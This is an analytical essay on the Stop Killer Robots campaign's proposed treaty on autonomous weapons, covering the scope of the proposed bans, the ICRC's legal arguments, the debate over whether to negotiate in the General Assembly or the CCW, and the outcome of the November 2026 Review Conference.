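A munition that recognises the shape of a tank aims at an object, but its user knows that the attack will probably kill the crew. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) classes such weapons as anti-materiel, while accepting that they may be lethal by design, and argues that aiming at the vehicle simplifies the moral and legal questions. Article 36 likewise compared the ban to the distinction between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. The campaign's treaty would therefore presumably regulate the munition rather than ban it. This rule is workable but hard to reconcile with the dignity argument, because the crew also die as a result of a sensor reading, and the weapon has not registered them as people at all. A better justification is the practical one that a tank remains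 a military target from one hour to the next, while a person may cease to be one.

An anti-personnel mine is a clearer case. The ICRC regards mines that their victims set off as rudimentary autonomous weapons. If a pressure plate counts as a sensor, the mine also meets the campaign's definition, and it plainly targets people. Most states already prohibit such mines under a 1997 treaty. A state outside that treaty might have to give up its mines if it joined the one the campaign proposes. The submission did not mention this. The ban would not affect mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

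Whether the campaign's treaty would ban a sentry gun depends on how its owners set it up. If the gun detects intruders and fires by itself, the treaty would ban it, even if it fired rubber bullets. It is not an autonomous weapon if a guard has to approve every shot, but it is one if the guard can only interrupt it, because it can then fire without approval. If the owners set it to shoot only at incoming drones, the treaty would regulate it instead of banning it. The gun is harder to classify if the guard approves every alarm without looking. In paragraph 7 of the United Nations report, several states insisted that "nominal human input" was not sufficient, and the campaign's treaty would need a similar clause to keep owners from easily evading the ban.

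### The ICRC's route to the same ban

The ICRC proposed almost the same prohibition in its own reply to the Secretary-General. It shared the campaign's ethical objection and added that killing by machine process undermines the agency of the person using force. However, it put its legal argument first, and that argument is stronger than the ethical one.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) notes that soldiers may not attack anyone who is surrendering, or who is defenceless because of wounds or sickness, and that a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one preparing to fire. Belgium and France treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful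 target if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. The user of an autonomous weapon has to settle such questions before the weapon has found the people concerned. The ICRC also warned that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter.

Heller thinks that recognising surrender largely means recognising objects, such as raised hands or a white flag. The disagreement among states about the white flag counts against this view, at least for some signals. Still, the ICRC's legal case depends on what sensors and software can do, and the ICRC wrote only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic situations without a significant risk of violations. A much better machine could weaken that case without affecting the campaign's.

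The ICRC also had better precedents. Treaties already protect people more strictly than objects from mines and certain lasers and bullets, and these bans have not stopped states from developing similar weapons for use against equipment. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects, so a ban on targeting people would confirm existing practice. The ICRC also argued that the ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed anti-personnel versions. The ICRC (2026) repeated the proposal in March 2026.

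### Gaza, policing and borders

The campaign's main example of digital dehumanisation in war is Israel's reported use of decision-support systems in Gaza, which its 2024 submission acknowledged are not autonomous weapons. The campaign cited the reports as evidence that haste, weak human control and the reduction of people to data points can contribute to devastating harm to civilians. In 2025 it went further, citing *+972 Magazine*'s report on a system called Lavender. It wrote that the systems suggested human targets, that people approved large numbers of them at high speed with minimal scrutiny, and that this had contributed directly to the harm.

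If these reports are accurate, they support the campaign's claim that human approval does not guarantee human judgement. Schwarz and Renic make the same point about American targeting software, with which an operator may approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. But the proposed ban would not have applied in Gaza, because a person approved each target. The Gaza example also weakens the link between dehumanisation and autonomy, since people can reduce others to data without using an autonomous weapon. The campaign seems to have recognised this. Its 2025 submission asked for further rules on military AI alongside the treaty, and warned that a decision-support system could become part of an autonomous weapon if an army connected it to an armed platform.

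The 2024 submission also warned, without giving an example of such use, that using autonomous weapons in policing and border control would undermine human rights law. The dignity argument is more persuasive here than in war, because suspects and migrants are not lawful targets merely by belonging to a group, and police may use force only under much stricter rules. The late Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on extrajudicial executions, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity" (ICRC, *Autonomous weapon systems*, 2018). The campaign used the same words about autonomous weapons that target people in any setting. In 2025 it added that automated killing endangers the presumption of innocence, which protects suspects but has little bearing on soldiers in battle.

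### How states and the Secretary-General responded

The term "digital dehumanisation" does not appear in the body of the Secretary-General's report, but states raised most of the concerns behind it. They worried that algorithmic bias would disproportionately affect marginalised groups (paragraph 46). Several found it unethical to target humans with autonomous weapons, and in particular to let machines decide to take a life (paragraph 47). Several feared a loss of dignity and "dehumanization" (paragraph 48). Some also raised the use of the weapons by police.

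The states' reasoning often differed from the campaign's. They feared dehumanisation partly because it could lead to unjustified violence and civilian casualties, whereas the campaign considered it wrong in itself. To address bias, they stressed documentation of data sets, testing and training, which regulate weapons rather than ban them. In a communiqué reprinted in annex I, 22 Ibero-American states called for meaningful human control "to prevent further dehumanization of war". In the campaign's view, human control cannot prevent dehumanisation when the target is a person. The states that came closest to this view asked, in paragraph 77, for a ban on targeting humans.

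In paragraph 90, Guterres drew his "moral line" against the autonomous targeting of humans, but his wording there for the treaty's prohibitions does not mention it. The sentry gun at the ammunition depot would cross that line, but it might not be prohibited if attentive guards oversaw it.

He was more specific in August 2026, when he and the ICRC's president called for a treaty prohibiting both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that deliberately target human beings, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). These two categories closely match the campaign's two prohibitions.

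## The call to negotiate through the General Assembly

States cannot turn either of the campaign's prohibitions into law until they agree where to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots wanted them to do so through the General Assembly, for roughly these reasons:

- Existing law is not enough, so states need a treaty.
- Some parties to the CCW do not want a treaty, and the consensus rule lets any one of them prevent negotiations there.
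- All UN member states belong to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, so a few opponents cannot stop it.
- The Assembly should therefore adopt a negotiating mandate as soon as possible.

The campaign wanted to preserve ten years of work in Geneva. It thought the talks there had given states a broad understanding of what autonomous weapons are and of the need for two tiers of rules, and that negotiators in another forum could build on this.

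Stop Killer Robots was pessimistic about the CCW because the parties had failed to agree on steps towards new law at the treaty's previous Review Conference, in 2021. The campaign accused a minority, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Human Rights Watch also blamed the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. The CCW has 128 parties, compared with the UN's 193 members.

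### Who supports a treaty

The campaign told Guterres that more than 115 states supported a legally binding instrument, a figure from its own research team, which keeps a list of states' positions. By September 2026 the total had reached 130. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes these as states that have expressed "general support" since monitoring began. A listed state may therefore have expressed its support years ago, and it may not favour the campaign's two prohibitions or negotiations in the General Assembly.

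Stop Killer Robots did not always distinguish between states that supported a treaty and states that called for negotiations. In October 2024 it told the First Committee that more than 120 states had called "to launch negotiations", a stronger claim than that they supported a treaty. The research team later counted 76 states willing to start negotiating on the basis of the expert group's text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. That count included states that had spoken only through a group, and some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a binding instrument.

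Support was also less common among the states most involved in the talks. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's session in March 2026, 13 supported a treaty, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

Automated Decision Research's review of the replies to Guterres counted 47 submissions that supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Klare and Liang reported the figure as 47 states, but only 49 of the 58 submissions came from individual states. The rest came from groups of states and intergovernmental bodies. Automated Decision Research may have caused some of the confusion, because in one sentence it described all 58 as "made by individual states".

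According to the same review, respondents in 27 of the 58 submissions considered the CCW the preferable or appropriate forum, and some of them wanted a treaty. Bulgaria and Chile proposed a new protocol to the CCW. Argentina also supported a treaty and called the CCW the appropriate forum, but saw advantages in holding discussions elsewhere too. Costa Rica came closer to the campaign's position by asking for an open negotiating mandate within the UN. Paragraph 61 of the UN report uses "the view was expressed", not "several States", to introduce the idea that the Assembly could begin negotiations, which suggests that very few replies proposed it. The campaign could show that most states supported a treaty, but not that most wanted to negotiate it in the Assembly.

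### The case for staying in Geneva

Several states told the Secretary-General that parallel talks could be counterproductive and fragment the work. They valued the expert group because it included the states with the most advanced weapons and balanced humanitarian concerns against self-defence. Several, including China, also wanted to keep consensus in negotiations on international security. Australia opposed a parallel process and, for the time being, a treaty. Russia opposed any treaty. In 2023 it had called the expert group the sole ideal forum, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

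Governments that oppose a treaty have an obvious reason to prefer Geneva, where they can block one. Bulgaria and Chile preferred Geneva even though they wanted a treaty, so the preference was not only a delaying tactic. The risk of fragmentation seems manageable, because the Assembly could instruct negotiators to start from the expert group's text.

The worry about who would join is harder to answer. A treaty binds only its parties, so if the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out, the campaign's rules would not apply to several of the states most able to build the weapons.

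Supporters of a separate process reply that states have negotiated outside the CCW before, producing the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but most states joined the mine ban and more than a hundred joined the ban on cluster munitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *The UN General Assembly Adopted the 2025 Resolution* reports that 138 states, more than have joined the treaty, voted for a resolution backing it, and only 2 voted against.

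The precedents are only partly encouraging. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both used these weapons after Russia invaded in 2022. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. Autonomous weapons may be harder to restrict, because armies increasingly see them as central to winning wars and outsiders would struggle to check whether a drone can attack without human approval.

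Groups of willing governments organised the negotiations on mines and cluster munitions outside the General Assembly. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a closer precedent for Stop Killer Robots' proposal, because the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference. However, the Assembly cannot make objecting states join a treaty. It also mandated the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

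States therefore have to choose between rules that the main military powers would accept and stronger rules that those powers might ignore. The cuts to the expert group's text in September 2026 show how much seeking those powers' agreement can weaken the rules. The campaign prefers stronger rules, which is reasonable if a treaty can influence states that don't join it, but its submission offered no evidence that this treaty would.

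Guterres encouraged work in both the CCW and the General Assembly. In paragraph 91 he called on the CCW's parties to complete the expert group's mandate as soon as possible, and on other states to attend as observers and consider joining the convention. In paragraph 92 he encouraged the Assembly to continue considering autonomous weapons, noting its near-universal membership and its ability to relate them to other questions of peace and security. He suggested informal consultations but did not specify where states should negotiate the treaty he wanted.

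### Resolution 79/62

The Assembly followed his suggestion of consultations. When Austria and its co-sponsors proposed a draft resolution in October 2024, Stop Killer Robots called it a "positive step forward" in its statement to the First Committee. The campaign expected the consultations to cover ethics, human rights and uses outside armed conflict, and urged states to support the resolution.

The committee approved the draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) nevertheless called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations. The campaign blamed a small number of highly militarised states for demanding changes, and concluded that the issue needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

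This conclusion does not follow from what happened. The First Committee is open to all UN members and votes on its resolutions, so the opponents could not have blocked a stronger text if enough states had supported it. The sponsors presumably gave way to keep a larger majority or to avoid undercutting the expert group. Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that a small number of states, "notably the United States", had vigorously opposed a negotiating mandate. When the full Assembly voted on the weaker text on 2 December, 166 states voted in favour, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and 15 states abstained. The United States neither voted against the text nor abstained.

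In resolution 79/62, the United Nations General Assembly again recognised the "valuable contributions" of civil society, among others. This time it also gave civil society a role, by arranging two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 that were open to the "full participation" of states, international organisations, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry.

The Assembly took care to protect the talks in Geneva. It required the consultations to support the expert group's mandate, which it wanted the group to fulfil, preferably by the end of 2025. It noted Guterres's calls for a treaty but did not endorse them, and it gave no negotiating mandate. Later that November, Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained to the CCW's parties that the opponents had for the time being confined formal work on a treaty to the CCW.

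### The consultations of May 2025

According to the Human Rights Watch news release *UN* (2025), officials from 96 countries, including at least two dozen that had not joined the CCW, attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. This supports the campaign's point about inclusion, since those two dozen or more countries could attend the expert group only as observers and had no part in its decisions.

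In a video message, Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026, but added that work under the CCW and elsewhere was "moving us in the right direction". Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, wanted all UN members to participate fully in shaping the rules, whatever their size or technological capability. Algeria argued that autonomous weapons challenge the right to life by removing human judgement from decisions to use lethal force, and El Salvador and Ireland raised similar concerns. Austria, Costa Rica, Guatemala and other states worried that nobody would be legally responsible for violations. Many states called for a treaty, and most of them wanted a strict ban on unpredictable systems.

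The campaign had an unusual role in presenting the Secretary-General's report. A UN disarmament official introduced the body of the report and the states' replies, and the campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, presented annex II, which contained civil society's replies. UN officials had reprinted those replies without summarising them, so the Assembly's members received a summary from one of the organisations that had replied.

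In *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG’s report*, Van Rooijen (2025) covered many arguments that had received less attention in Geneva. She described fears that an arms race would harm the Global South and take money from health care and education. She also reported Amnesty International's argument that a ban on targeting people would effectively keep autonomous weapons out of policing, where the decision to use force depends on human judgement. Others had warned that connecting such weapons to nuclear command could cause an accidental nuclear war.

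Her summary made the replies sound more representative than they were. She described the views of "industry representatives", although annex II has no industry section. She listed the need for a binding treaty among the principles common to all these groups. Nearly all the civil-society replies supported that principle, but the PEAC Institute's did not. In the speech, she did not mention the disagreement over the forum or ask for a mandate from the Assembly.

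### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

The consultations did not lead the General Assembly to take over the negotiations. In resolution 80/57, adopted on 1 December 2025, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations". That phrase had not appeared in its earlier resolutions, but it implied that the next step would also take place in Geneva. The Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not arrange any, so civil society lost the forum it had gained the year before.

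Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) again used the phrase "extremely disappointing". By then the campaign had also begun to view the work in Geneva more favourably, where 42 states had just said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. The campaign called this common ground a good enough starting point and urged states to begin immediately "with all those who are willing to do so".

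The First Committee approved the resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations voting record. In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That resolution evidently did not open negotiations, since observers were still calling for a process outside the CCW a month later.

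The full Assembly's majority has grown since 2023, when 152 states voted in favour, but the First Committee's has not grown from the 164 votes that approved the original draft that year. States have been willing to vote for resolutions that express concern and support the expert group, but the totals do not show how many would vote for negotiations that the United States and Russia opposed.

### A change of position before the Review Conference

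By August 2026 the campaign had stopped insisting on negotiating through the General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asked the CCW's parties to approve negotiations on a protocol at their Review Conference in November, and said the route or forum was "less important than starting the process itself". The campaign wanted the negotiations to last one year and to consider the ban on weapons that target people, which was missing from the expert group's text.

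The paper also described a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority (at least 65) agrees, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to every state.

This procedure weakens the campaign's 2024 argument, because reluctant parties may be unable to prevent negotiations under the CCW. They might still prevent the conference from adopting a protocol. Article 8 requires it to do so in the same manner as the original treaty, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that the protocol needs consensus too.

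### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Stop Killer Robots headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a similar figure at the midpoint.

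Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes to the proposed mandate. Magnus Løvold favours a treaty, but his account of the sequence of changes is specific, and Rauf's account of the outcome agrees with it.

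| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
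| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had supported the original proposal, and a dozen states had wanted a deadline of one year. By 2:00 on Saturday the majority had already given up the commitment to a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and the others removed both. Delegates had heard that Moscow had not authorized the Russian team to agree to any negotiations.

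The parties gave themselves 2027 and 2028 to complete the instrument. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Van Rooijen warned that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk.

In 2024 the campaign predicted that the CCW could make no progress on a treaty because some parties did not want one. The parties did not agree to negotiate, for the reason the campaign gave. Most wanted a binding protocol, but the consensus rule allowed a few to block negotiations.

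But the prediction was too absolute. The expert group's previous task was to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in November 2026 the parties agreed to produce the instrument itself. They left its legal status open, so they could still adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision did little to make this likely, however, because Russia and the United States would have to accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026, and Løvold points out that either of them could veto it.

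The campaign's confidence in the General Assembly has had no comparable test, because states have never asked the Assembly to vote on a negotiating mandate. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW, as governments did to ban cluster munitions, but will probably wait to see what the next two years produce. They could also use Article 8 of the CCW. By September 2026, seventy parties had supported negotiations on the expert group's text, five more than Article 8 requires. However, these parties had endorsed versions that still contained the safeguards deleted at the end of that month's session, and many had asked for a consensus outcome. It is therefore unclear how many would support negotiations despite Russian and American objections.
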